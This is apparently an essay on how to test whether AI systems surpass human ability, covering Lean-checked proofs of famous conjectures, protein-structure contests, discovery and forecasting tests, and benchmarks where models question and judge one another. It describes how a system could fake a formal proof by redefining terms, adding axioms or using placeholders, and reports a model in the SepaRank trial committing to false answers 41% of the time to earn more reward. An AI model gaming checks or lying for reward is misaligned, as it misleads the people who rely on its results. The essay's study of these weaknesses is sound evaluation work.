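A failure on this test is hard to interpret. A model may find a correct argument and run out of money while translating it into Lean, especially if Mathlib lacks the theorems it needs. Some of the conjectures might also be impossible to prove or disprove from Lean's axioms.

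### Whether the formal statement means what the problem meant

Lean guarantees only that a proof establishes the exact statement somebody typed. One of the 68 conjectures, the Erdős–Straus conjecture, claims that for every whole number *n* above 2 there are different positive whole numbers *x*, *y* and *z* with

4/n = 1/x + 1/y + 1/z

For example, 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. But when Lean divides one natural number by another, it discards the remainder, so 4/5 is 0, and so are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. If the person formalising the conjecture forgot to specify fractions, then 2, 3 and 4 would satisfy the equation for every *n* above 4, and 1, 2 and 3 would satisfy it for the remaining values. Lean would correctly accept this proof, even though it doesn't prove the original conjecture.

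Real cases are usually subtler. In an earlier project, a proof-searching AI agent worked through 353 formal statements about Erdős problems and resolved nine, which belonged to seven problems. Adamczewski and Bloom consider only four of those problems unambiguously solved. The answer to Problem 741 depends on what "density" means. Density is roughly the share of whole numbers that belong to a set. That share may keep rising and falling as one counts higher, so a formal statement must specify whether density means a value the share settles on, the highest level it keeps returning to, or the lowest. The agent disproved the first version and proved the second, and the third remains open.

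A statement is more trustworthy if people wrote it before anyone had a proof to promote. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe how the Riemann hypothesis got into Mathlib. In slightly simplified form, the statement is:

```
∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 →
  (¬ ∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) → s ≠ 1 → s.re = 1 / 2
```

In Mathlib, the Riemann hypothesis is the statement that wherever the Riemann zeta function equals zero, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, the input has real part 1/2. The condition `s ≠ 1` is there because the function has no natural value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere. Someone who had posted a supposed Lean proof of the hypothesis later admitted that they hadn't fully understood how Lean handles such restrictions. Mathlib contains proofs of known facts about its zeta function, such as its value at 2,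 which would probably have failed if the definition were wrong.

A dishonest or over-eager system could also keep the wording of the statement but change the definition of a term in it. For example, it could redefine "prime" so that a theorem about primes became trivially true. It could also add the conclusion as an axiom, or use `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Adamczewski and Bloom guard against this with Comparator, a program from the organisation that develops Lean. Comparator requires the statement and every definition behind it to match a trusted copy, allows only Lean's three standard axioms, and rechecks the whole proof with the kernel.

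People still have to confirm that the trusted copy matches the intended problem. Fifty of the 68 statements came from an existing library that Google DeepMind maintains. AI wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. When Epoch AI released the test, it warned that errors might remain.

### What people and machines have checked

The most famous claims of autumn 2026 had very different kinds of check behind them by late November:

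| Claim | Machine check | Human check | Still unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes equations break down under an outside force (OpenAI, September) | Lean accepted a proof | A Cambridge team compared the Lean proof with the paper and found that they differ | The written paper as a whole |
| Yang–Mills theory exists (OpenAI, October) | Lean accepted a proof of about 1 million lines | Five physicists compared the formal statement with the problem | The 1,147-page written proof, which is unpublished |
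| Riemann hypothesis (Levent Alpöge with Claude, November) | Several checkers accepted a proof of 17 million lines | Lean experts confirmed the formal statement | The ideas, since nobody has read the whole proof |
| Navier–Stokes equations break down without a force (Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge, November) | None reported | None outside the team | The whole argument, which relies on an unreleased data file |

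The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute's prize problem asks whether a three-dimensional fluid that starts out moving smoothly always keeps moving smoothly. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) answers no when an outside force acts on the fluid. In its example, a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest, and part of the fluid spins into an ever thinner vortex whose speed grows without limit in a finite time, while the total energy stays finite. Proving any one of four statements, A to D, in Clay's official description would settle the problem. OpenAI claims to prove C and D, which both allow a force. The version without a force remained open. Three days later, Clay said the problem had "apparently been settled" and promised an unhurried review, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

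GPT-6 Astra translated the argument into Lean in 17 hours. In October, Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge showed that the Lean proof doesn't match the written one. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the successful Lean check doesn't show that the written proof is correct. Mathematicians still have to check the paper by hand, and it is 166 pages long according to Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*.

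Yang–Mills theory is the mathematical framework that physicists use for three of the four fundamental forces. OpenAI claims to have proved only the first half of the corresponding Clay problem, that the theory has a sound mathematical footing. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the five physicists on OpenAI's committee "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof. But they didn't need to understand it to compare a formal statement with a problem they knew well.

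The Riemann proof received the most thorough machine check. Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on 20 November, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) says they ran it through Lean's kernel and several independent checkers, two of which come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. The certificate covers the classical hypothesis, as already stated in Mathlib. Alpöge also claims a broader version. Clay hasn't decided whether to award him the prize, and its president told the BBC that the rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

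The checks are patchier for the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October, the release that solved so many of Bloom's problems. Genewein and colleagues say that many, but not all, have Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the rest could contain errors. Even a Lean proof needs some checking by outsiders. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, suggests asking whether the formal statement matches the informal one, whether the code runs, whether it proves the theorem as stated, and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that, by 12 November, nobody had run these tests on many of the October results.

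Genewein and colleagues also mention a proposed Lean proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers' advantage over ordinary ones, but they don't describe any outside check of it. They list two candidate refutations, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic's Claude, of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems. These results are weaker evidence than the Riemann proof until somebody asks Buzzard's questions about them.

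### From "unsolved" to "smarter than humanity"

With the Riemann proof, a person working with an AI system did something that humanity hadn't managed in more than 160 years. Whether it shows more intelligence than humanity's depends partly on how hard humanity had tried. If three independent attempts at a problem have failed, each could still have had a chance of success as high as 63%, because three attempts with that chance would all fail about 5% of the time. After 300 failures, the same calculation gives an upper limit below 1%.

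Bloom has criticised the use of Erdős problems as a measure of AI, partly because the effort people had put into them varies so much. Many of those that AI solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known techniques. He makes exceptions for three, including the unit distance problem, because they were famous and had been the subject of many papers. But even a famous problem may have received little direct effort. Many experts spent little time on the Riemann hypothesis itself because they saw no clear way to attack it, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof builds on work that Tadeusz Balaban did in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, told Mint that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". If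 he is right, humans were capable of solving the problem, but too few worked on it.

Balaban's role also raises the question of credit. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof relied heavily on a strategy by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had already built similar breakdowns, but with forces that weren't smooth enough to satisfy Clay. I think this reliance counts against the AI less than it seems to, because every mathematician builds on earlier work, and the two researchers' colleagues could read the same papers.

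Human guidance is a more serious problem. OpenAI's staff gave different groups of agents different versions of the question, moved agents to Navier–Stokes after a success on a related problem, and used another AI tool to pass the best ideas between groups. Alpöge steered Claude towards a promising approach, although he says Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. These results therefore compare people with AI to people without it. Nobody helped the model in the Erdős runs, so they are better evidence about the AI alone.

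Developers may also report only their successes. In August, OpenAI published ten results from an early version of Astra. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000, which Willison (2026) took to mean $2,000 per problem. He pointed out that the company hadn't said how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. The model's success rate would be 100% if it tried only those ten problems, but 1% if it tried 1,000, and each solution would then have cost $200,000. OpenAI had also said that there had been no progress on the main result for any of the ten problems in at least a decade, but experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting solutions used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

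Budgets differ just as much. An OpenAI researcher estimated that computing for the Navier–Stokes effort cost several million dollars, and $3 million would pay for 10,000 attempts at $300 each. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished 88 hours after the first agents started. That is at most 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of non-stop work by one agent. The ideal human team in Genewein and colleagues' definition would put in 100,000 years, and no real group of mathematicians has ever had close to that much time for one problem.

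A list of unsolved problems is also biased against people, because it leaves out everything they have solved. Humanity's score on Bloom's list was zero by construction, so a system could only tie or win. A list of problems that people had solved and AI hadn't would give the opposite result. The First Proof project partly corrects for this by using problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published. In its second round, at least one of four AI systems got a passing grade on seven of the ten problems. However, the grading required thirty human referees, and the project has only a few problems.

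### A fairer contest

Bloom's list answers several of these objections. He fixed the problems in advance, every model got the same budget, and the researchers reported the failures. A fixed list also helps when companies are secretive about their attempts. People outside OpenAI may not know how many problems it tried in October, but they can see that 51 of the 68 were still unsolved at the end of the month. Solving 17 in about two months is also impressive, since most of them had received a great deal of attention for decades.

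The list lacks a measure of past effort. Before any system starts work, the organisers could record how many people have published on each problem, over how many years, and how far they have got. They could then give the most weight to problems with a long record of serious attempts. They should also publish the total spent on each system, including failed runs and any training aimed at the listed problems.

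Estimating what people could achieve would require paying them to try. Teams of specialists could work on the same problems for a year or two, with the same literature and a budget comparable to the AI system's, but without AI. Both sides would keep their results sealed until the deadline so that neither could learn from the other. The list should also include some problems that people have solved but not published, so that the AI could fail where people have succeeded. This would be expensive, and the human teams might still solve almost nothing, but their failure would be much better evidence of human limits than the problems having stayed open through decades of occasional attention.

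Even this contest would need people to decide which problems matter. Bloom calls his selection "very personal and subjective", and seven of his 68 problems concern one favourite topic, sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum. The contest would also test only the ability to answer questions already asked. The mathematician Daniel Litt, whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote, says that in his own work, formulating a crucial intermediate result is often much harder than proving it.

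## Predictions and inventions tested by experiment

Experiments can often check claims about the physical world, which proof assistants can't. If a system predicts that a new alloy melts at 1,450°C, a laboratory can heat a sample and measure the temperature at which it melts. The staff don't have to understand how the system arrived at that number, but they still have to build the furnace, decide what to measure and read the instrument correctly.

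### A blind contest for protein shapes

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes, and the shape largely determines what a protein does. Measuring a protein's shape can take months. Since 1994, research groups have tested their methods for predicting these shapes in a contest held every two years, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP).

Laboratories tell the organisers about protein structures they haven't yet published. Almost nobody knows these structures, so no contestant can have memorised them. The organisers send out only the amino acid sequences, and the groups typically have three weeks to make their predictions, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*. Independent assessors then score the predictions blind, as *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* describes. Until the predictions are in, the laboratories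 may not publish papers or preprints, release their data or present it at conferences, according to the 2026 call for targets from PDBj, the Japanese branch of the Protein Data Bank.

The main score is called GDT_TS. A program lays the predicted shape over the measured one and checks the position of one carbon atom in each amino acid:

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

Here P₁ is the percentage of these atoms that lie within 1 ångström of their measured position, P₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the width of a hydrogen atom. If the four percentages are 60, 80, 95 and 100, the score is 83.75.

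DeepMind's AlphaFold2 won the 2020 contest in predicting protein shapes with a total score two to three times that of the next groups, according to *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement*. The total adds up z-scores, which count how many standard deviations a group is above the average, so AlphaFold2's shapes weren't two or three times as accurate. For example, if the average group scores 60 on a target and the standard deviation is 10, a score of 75 has a z-score of 1.5 and a score of 90 has a z-score of 3. The second z-score is twice the first, although the score itself is only 20% higher.

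The best predictions for each target were still remarkably accurate, with a median GDT_TS above 90. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) say in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* that AlphaFold2 largely solved the problem for single proteins. The baseline was also strong, because specialists had competed on this task for 26 years under the same rules. But every contestant was a team of people with a program, and DeepMind's team won with one that had learned from structures experimenters had spent decades collecting.

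The 2024 round drew 110 groups from 22 countries, and the scores for single proteins hardly rose. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think that most predictions already match the measurements as closely as measurement error allows. If an experimenter has placed one loop of a protein 3 ångströms from its true position, a prediction that puts the loop in the right place loses points. The experimental answer can be wrong too, then, but laboratories keep the raw data behind it. For three targets in 2024, an assessor compared the predicted and experimental structures with the raw microscope data and suggested possible improvements to the experimental structure.

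A better system could still stand out on harder targets. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that even the leading groups predicted with high accuracy only slightly more than half of the protein complexes, in which several chains fit together. For RNA, almost all predictions were poor unless a related structure was already known, and despite AlphaFold's success with proteins, deep learning did no better than older methods. Kryshtafovych and colleagues suspect that the main reason is a shortage of data, because experimenters have measured far fewer RNA structures than protein structures.

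The best single method for predicting the structures of individual proteins in CASP's 2024 round ran without human help. Methods with human input had done better than automatic ones for much of CASP's history, so the 2024 result comes closer to comparing people with machines than the 2020 result did. The conference for the 2026 round is scheduled for December.

### Designs that have to work

An invention can beat the best existing one by any margin that physics allows, whereas a predicted shape can at best be correct. Protein engineers design binders, small proteins that bind tightly to a target, as many drugs do. Designing one from scratch has usually taken months. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that two outside firms made and tested designs by Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic says that some of the strongest bound several times more tightly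 than the best published result.

The firms measured whether each protein bound to its target, so the result did not depend on anyone's opinion of the design. The human baseline is less certain, because the best published result may come from one laboratory that spent a few months on the problem. People also chose binding as the measure, and a protein that binds tightly may still be useless as a medicine because it is toxic or never reaches the right tissue. Finding that out takes much longer than the few weeks a binding test takes.

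Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* says that most AI-enabled discoveries so far have come in areas where checking is relatively fast. AI may be better in those areas, or it may have made equally good suggestions elsewhere that nobody has had time to test.

### Rediscovering relativity

Testers could avoid some of the wait by using discoveries that people have already confirmed. Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld (2025), in *The Einstein Test*, propose withholding a past breakthrough from an AI system to see whether the system can make it independently. For special relativity, the system would learn from everything available before Einstein's 1905 paper and then be given the puzzles that prompted his work, such as the behaviour of light. It would pass if it produced a theory formally equivalent to Einstein's, or a broader one that included his.

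A committee of scientists, historians and AI researchers would run the test. It would approve the developers' training method before revealing which breakthrough it had chosen, so that they couldn't tailor the method to it. The system could request experiments. A separate team would supply the results if people of the period could have done the experiment, unless it cost far more than the original discovery had. The instructions must not suggest that an answer exists, and the system may give up. Benrimoh and colleagues exclude discoveries made by luck, such as penicillin, or by exhaustive search.

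It is hard to keep later knowledge out of the training data. A scan of an 1890s textbook may include a preface from a 1920s reprint, or a library may have recorded the wrong year. If one document in 10,000 is really from after 1905, a collection of ten million contains 1,000 such documents. Searching for the word "relativity" won't find them all, because a later author may use the idea without naming it.

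People can also give the answer away through the questions they ask. Asking what would follow if every observer measured the same speed of light reveals one of Einstein's two starting assumptions. Even a neutral question helps, because whoever chose it knew it led to a breakthrough. Physicists in 1905 had many puzzles and couldn't know which they were ready to solve.

A team based at the University of Zurich trained a family of small language models, Ranke-4B, only on old text. Each version has a different cut-off date, the earliest in 1913. The 1913 version could be tested on general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, but not on special relativity, which he published before the cut-off. It has only four billion parameters (adjustable numbers), far fewer than today's leading models, so its failure would be weak evidence about them.

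A larger model would run short of old text to learn from. Benrimoh and colleagues accept that a system could fail the test for lack of data and still become superintelligent if trained on everything available today. They regard a pass as strong evidence that superintelligence is possible, because the system would have matched one of humanity's greatest insights. But matching a human achievement doesn't show that a system surpasses humanity, and the hints would make even a match less impressive.

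The proposed second stage would be more informative. The winning systems would train on all current knowledge and work on unsolved problems. These problems would have no known answers to leak, and in physics an experiment could check the result.

### Forecasting scientific results

Testers can also ask about discoveries published after a model's training data end. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on questions about 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. The models had to say whether an advance would happen by a given date, pick the successful method from four options, propose a method of their own and predict when the result would appear.

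GPT-5.4 picked the right method 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best models correctly predicted whether an advance would happen 52.6% of the time, less than the 57% they would have scored by always answering "no." GPT-5.4's own proposals scored 5 out of 10 overall but only 3.3 for resembling what the scientists had done. All six models predicted dates that were too late on average, GPT-5.4 by 9.5 months.

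The yes-or-no result may reflect the questions more than the models' foresight. GPT-5.4 scored 49.1% on advances made after its training cut-off and about 50.3% on earlier ones, which should have been much easier because it had presumably read about some of them.

One question described a specific finding about opioid drugs in mice and asked whether a method would show it by December 2025. GPT-5.4 answered no, partly because it considered such a narrow result unlikely by then. The result did appear, though that reasoning is sensible for almost any narrow prediction. The model then answered yes to an altered version in which the drugs did not strengthen pain relief. That answer was also wrong according to the answer key.

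The multiple-choice questions have the opposite problem, because they reveal that one of the four methods worked. A scientist deciding whether to spend five years on a project doesn't have that information. More capable models have appeared since. To compare any of them with humanity, testers would have to ask scientists the same questions before the results came out, as forecasting tournaments do for public events.

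### When the measurement comes late

A correct prediction can look wrong for years, like the cancer in Manheim's example that an AI system detects before any doctor can. A follow-up study could show that the system was right. Suppose that doctors have cleared 10,000 people and that the system flags 100 of them. Over the next two years, 30 of those 100 develop cancer, compared with 50 of the other 9,900:

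flagged: 30 / 100 = 30%

not flagged: 50 / 9,900 ≈ 0.5%

On the day of the scans, the system appeared to have made 100 mistakes. Two years later, 30 of them look like early detections.

The researchers would also need to check that each tumour grew where the system had marked it. Otherwise, the system might only have recognised people at high risk, for example from signs of smoking. The doctors must not know whom it flagged, because they would examine those people more closely and find more cancers. But keeping the flags secret means withholding a possible early diagnosis.

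Using stored scans avoids both that problem and the wait for results. Researchers can run the system on scans from ten years ago and compare its answers with the patients' later medical records, as long as neither was in its training data. But the system would still get no credit for finding tumours that never grow enough for a doctor to notice.

Old records help much less with a treatment that doctors consider wrong, because nobody has received it. A randomised trial could give the system's choice to half of the patients, but the people who approve trials would have to accept a treatment that experts expect to do harm. The trial would also have to be large. If the usual treatment cures 50% of patients and the system's cures 55%, researchers need about 1,560 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Researchers are therefore most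 likely to test suggestions that experts already find plausible, and a system far ahead of the experts might make few such suggestions.

Manheim gives another case in which people's choices hide a system's ability. He says self-driving cars already have fewer accidents than human drivers but have to obey the speed limit. They might also be safer than people at much higher speeds, but the accident figures wouldn't show it.

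### Who discovered the enzymes?

An experiment can confirm that a discovery is real without showing who made it. Anthropic said in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) that Claude had "autonomously discovered" the system. About 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching a DNA database for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. One agent found an unusual enzyme gene next to a series of short repeats in viruses that infect bacteria. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

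According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, Anthropic's scientists then ran laboratory experiments that suggest the enzyme system might be programmable, as CRISPR is. Its function is unknown, and other scientists haven't yet reviewed the results.

Days later, the computational biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre said his group at the University of Copenhagen had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he had shared drafts of his dissertation and an unpublished manuscript with Claude. Anthropic replied that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations and knew of no published description of the system. Anthropic said Claude's key contribution was the link between the enzyme, the repeats and a second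 protein, which Mestre says his group had found more than a year earlier.

Mestre acknowledges he can't show that Anthropic took his work. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he says it is more plausible that the search relied on more human direction and prior knowledge than "autonomous discovery" suggests. Anthropic's scientists gave the agents five example enzymes but didn't publish their exact prompts. The prompts and the agents' full logs would show how much people steered the search. To test whether the model had learned of Mestre's findings in training, Anthropic could repeat the search with a model whose training ended before he shared them, although an older model might fail just because it is weaker.

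People could have done this work, even if Claude did it without help. Anthropic estimates that such an analysis would take an experienced scientist weeks to months. The agents worked for 950 × 21 = 19,950 hours in total, whereas six months of full-time work by one person is about 1,000 hours. Claude finished much sooner only because so many copies worked at once.

For most discoveries, nobody knows how long humanity would have needed without the AI. In this case, if Mestre is right, people made the discovery first. He came across the enzymes in 2022, a year before Anthropic released Claude. But his group later used Claude in its research, so its work isn't a purely human baseline. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also said that a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system.

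Without Mestre's objection, the published record would have shown an AI system finding something no person had found. Before making such a claim, a company should ask specialists what they know but haven't published. A few phone calls might have been enough in this case. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, told the New York Times that he and others had been talking with Mestre about the enzymes "for years".

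## AI systems that set and dispute questions for one another

Proof assistants and experiments can confirm answers that no person understands, but people usually still write the questions. If AI systems keep improving, people may no longer be able to write questions that are hard enough or to grade the answers. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, call this the "post-comprehension regime". They add that people would struggle to tell a hard question from a badly worded one. One proposed solution is to have AI systems test each other.

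In the simplest version, used in *LivingArena* (2026), one model asks questions and another answers them. The answerer gets a point for each correct answer, and the questioner gets a point for each wrong one. Someone has to decide which answers are correct. If the questioner decides, it can win points by asking "What number am I thinking of?" or by asking for the factors of a number it made by multiplying two secret primes.

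### Points for dividing the others

Han, Moschopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Intelligence Beyond Human Scale*, put each question to several systems at once. In their game, SepaRank, a system called the proposer writes a yes-or-no question and commits to an answer. Other systems, the solvers, then each report a probability that the committed answer is yes. The proposer earns more when the solvers disagree more. The website arxiviq, in *measuring intelligence beyond human*, a summary of the paper, gives the formula as

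proposer's reward = 4 × variance of the solvers' probabilities

Multiplying the variance by 4 puts the reward on a scale from 0 to 1. If five solvers report 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, the variance is 0.136 and the proposer's reward is 0.54. If all five report 0.9, the reward is 0.

Each solver's penalty is its Brier score, with the committed answer in place of a real outcome.

These rules remove the reward for unfair questions without needing a referee. If the proposer asks whether it is thinking of an even number, a sensible solver reports a probability of 0.5. When all the solvers do that, their answers have zero variance, so the proposer gets no reward.

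A proposer could still exaggerate small differences between solvers. Suppose one solver is 99% sure of each of 20 unrelated facts and another is 90% sure. If the proposer asks whether all 20 are true, the solvers should answer about 82% and 12%. Han and colleagues think such a question may be a fair way to make a challenge harder, and no model tried it in their trial.

### The trial with eleven models

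The trial had two versions, each with ten games of 20 rounds. The proposer wrote a short Python program that returned 0 or 1 in one version and a question in English in the other. Eleven models from five companies took turns as proposer, and five of the others answered each time. To save money, the researchers set the models to do as little reasoning as possible. They put each model's results as proposer and solver on a common scale and weighted them equally in its total score.

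The researchers' post, *how to measure intelligence beyond human scale*, reports that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 took the top two places in both versions and GPT-4o-mini came last. GPT-4o-mini's average penalty was 0.388, worse than the 0.25 it would have received by always answering 50%. For the program version, arxiviq gives total scores of 12.9 for GPT-5.5, 9.7 for GPT-5.4 and −6.9 for GPT-4o-mini. In the English version, the top two were too close to rank.

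The SepaRank ranking also resembled those from ordinary tests. Its correlation with the models' average on other benchmarks was 0.94. For single benchmarks, the correlation ranged from 0.95 on Winogrande, a test of common sense, to 0.61 on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school arithmetic problems. With eleven models at most, a correlation of 0.61 could easily reflect a true value anywhere from about zero to nearly 0.9. The higher correlations are stronger evidence, but only that SepaRank ranks models much as tests written by people do.

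People can also easily check the answers to the sample questions. Two of the questions are whether Windsor, Ontario, is farther south than Detroit and whether France has a land border with Brazil. Anyone with an atlas can find that both answers are yes (France borders Brazil through French Guiana). The trial therefore didn't test SepaRank in the situation it was designed for, where people can't check the answers.

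### False answers earned more

SepaRank scores solvers against the answer the proposer committed to, whether or not it is true. In the program version, the researchers could check that answer by running the program. Proposers committed to the program's real output 87% of the time, but false commitments earned them 2.4 times as much as honest ones, possibly because some solvers trusted the program while others expected a trick.

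GPT-5.5 had the best score and was also the least honest proposer. According to arxiviq, it committed to a false answer 41% of the time. It sometimes used the same program in two games, committing to the true answer in one and a false answer in the other.

Claude Opus 4.8 committed honestly 97.5% of the time and put explanatory comments in 92% of its programs. This helped the solvers agree, so the model earned little as a proposer. It had the third-lowest penalty as a solver but finished fifth overall.

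In a further trial, solvers could see who had written each question and were told to reason before answering. One proposer repeatedly asked whether the year was 2025 and committed to yes as the answer. It had also done this for 2026. The model Kimi K2.7 identified this pattern and reported complete certainty that the next committed answer would be yes, whatever the year was.

Han and colleagues argue that dividing other systems requires understanding their abilities and intentions, which is part of intelligence. This is reasonable, but a system could excel at predicting its rivals' lies without being any better at physics.

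Even an honest proposer can commit to a wrong answer by mistake. A solver that knows the right answer then receives a high penalty unless it also predicts the mistake. The committed answer serves as an answer key, so it has the same weakness as a key written by experts.

A proposer far more capable than the solvers would also get no credit for its hardest questions. If none of the solvers had any idea of the answer, they would all report 50% and the reward would be zero. The proposer would have to ask questions at the solvers' level to earn points.

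### Answers that stand until someone finds an error

Marro and colleagues' method, critique-resilient benchmarking, has no answer key. It counts an answer as correct until a critic produces a witness against it, which is a short piece of evidence that a judge can check without checking the whole answer.

In one of their examples, an answer gave the formula for the Hilbert–Schmidt norm but called it the trace norm. Both norms measure the size of an operator, a mathematical object that has numbers called eigenvalues. For an operator whose only nonzero eigenvalues are 3 and 4, the trace norm is 3 + 4 = 7, and the Hilbert–Schmidt norm is √(3² + 4²) = 5. A judge can confirm the mistake from the two definitions without following the rest of the argument.

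A model first writes a question and its own answer. Every other model then looks for faults in both, and one confirmed fault removes the question. This discourages questions that even the author can't answer. Next, another model answers the question, and the author either accepts the answer or objects with a witness (specific evidence of an error).

The two models can debate the objection for up to five turns each. The models not involved then vote on it. If they all agree, their verdict stands, and otherwise a person decides.

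A question's author can object that an answer is wrong or too obscure to check, and the answerer loses if the judges uphold either objection. A system could therefore lose with a correct proof if neither the critics nor the judges could fill in its missing steps. To do well, it has to be right and clear enough for less capable judges to follow.

A valid witness proves that an answer is wrong. If nobody finds one, the answer may be right, or the critics may have missed the error.

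### Ranking eight models in mathematics

Marro and colleagues turn the results into ratings with a version of the Bradley-Terry model, which uses the same kind of curve as Elo:

probability that the answer survives = 1 / (1 + e^−(β − α − δ))

Here β is the answerer's strength, α is the author's strength at writing hard questions and finding errors, and δ is how much harder the question is than the author's usual ones. If β is 3, α is 1 and δ is 0, the answer has an 88% chance of surviving. Raising δ to 2 lowers the chance to 50%.

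The system that writes a question gets a single score for writing hard questions and finding errors in answers, because the results can't separate the two skills. An answer may stand because the question was easy or because the system that wrote it missed an error in the answer.

The researchers tested eight models, from the old GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, in 44 areas of mathematics. Each model wrote one question per area and the other seven tried to answer it, which gave 352 questions and 2,464 question-answerer pairs. Without the faulty questions, 1,897 pairs remained. The answerers won 1,226 of these, and the models that wrote the questions won 671. The four strongest models produced a valid question in every area, but GPT-3.5 did so in only eight, even with up to five attempts per area.

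The answerers' ratings correlated at 0.82 to 0.85 with scores on three mathematics competitions. Using ratings calculated from some of the questions, the researchers correctly predicted 92% of the outcomes on the rest. Always predicting the more common outcome would have been correct 65% of the time.

Some wrong answers survived. The researchers had a stronger model, GPT-5.4, compare surviving answers to the same question, and it found that 160 of 3,779 pairs contradicted each other. If GPT-5.4 was right about a contradiction, at least one answer in that pair must be wrong. Among the four strongest models, at most 0.4% of pairs conflicted. This low rate is encouraging, but the check can't detect mistakes that both models make.

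### When weaker models replaced the human judges

Marro and colleagues also replaced the human judges with each of the eight models. The rankings hardly changed, with correlations of 0.98 to 1 with the originals, even when the judge was GPT-3.5, which got only 16% of its own answers right. They concluded from this that judging an objection is much easier than answering the question.

That conclusion is plausible, but this result is weak evidence for it. People decided only 61 claims in the main experiment because the AI panels settled most objections unanimously, so replacing those people could hardly have changed a ranking based on 1,897 outcomes. In the example about norms, GPT-3.5 wrote that the objection was valid and then voted to reject it.

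The researchers also compared the models' verdicts on objections with GPT-5.4's. GPT-3.5 agreed with GPT-5.4 95% of the time. But most objections were probably valid, since the AI panels unanimously upheld 566 and rejected only 10. A judge that upheld every objection would have agreed with about 98% of those verdicts. A better test would include many more false objections, especially persuasive ones.

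The human judges had master's degrees or doctorates in mathematics or computer science and could use any tool, including language models. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well unaided people could judge disputes between systems far more capable than they are.

### How a weak judge can check a strong prover

Computer scientists have studied a similar problem since the 1980s. In an interactive proof, a judge with limited computing time questions a prover that has unlimited computing power and may lie. The judge can choose questions at random. An honest prover must be able to convince the judge of any true claim, and no prover may have more than a tiny chance of convincing the judge of a false one.

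For example, take the formula

f(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y + 3xy

and add up its values for the four cases in which *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1. The values are 1, 3, 2 and 7, so the total is 13. Suppose a dishonest prover claims that the total is 14, and the judge wants to find out without adding up all four values.

The judge asks for a formula that gives the sum over both values of *y* for any *x*. The correct one is 7x + 3, which gives 3 when *x* is 0 and 10 when *x* is 1. Those add up to 13, so the prover has to send a false formula, such as 8x + 3, which gives 3 and 11.

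Now the judge picks a random number for *x* from 0 to 999, say 5. The false formula gives 43, so the prover has to defend the claim that f(5, 0) + f(5, 1) = 43. The real sum is 38. The judge next asks for a formula for f(5, y). The correct one is 11 + 16y, but that would expose the lie, so the prover sends 11 + 21y. The judge picks another random number, say *y* = 4, for which this formula gives 95. Finally, the judge works out f(5, 4) directly and gets 75, not 95, which shows that the prover was lying.

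The prover avoids detection only if the judge picks a number at which a false formula and the correct one agree. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so the chance is at most one in 1,000 per round.

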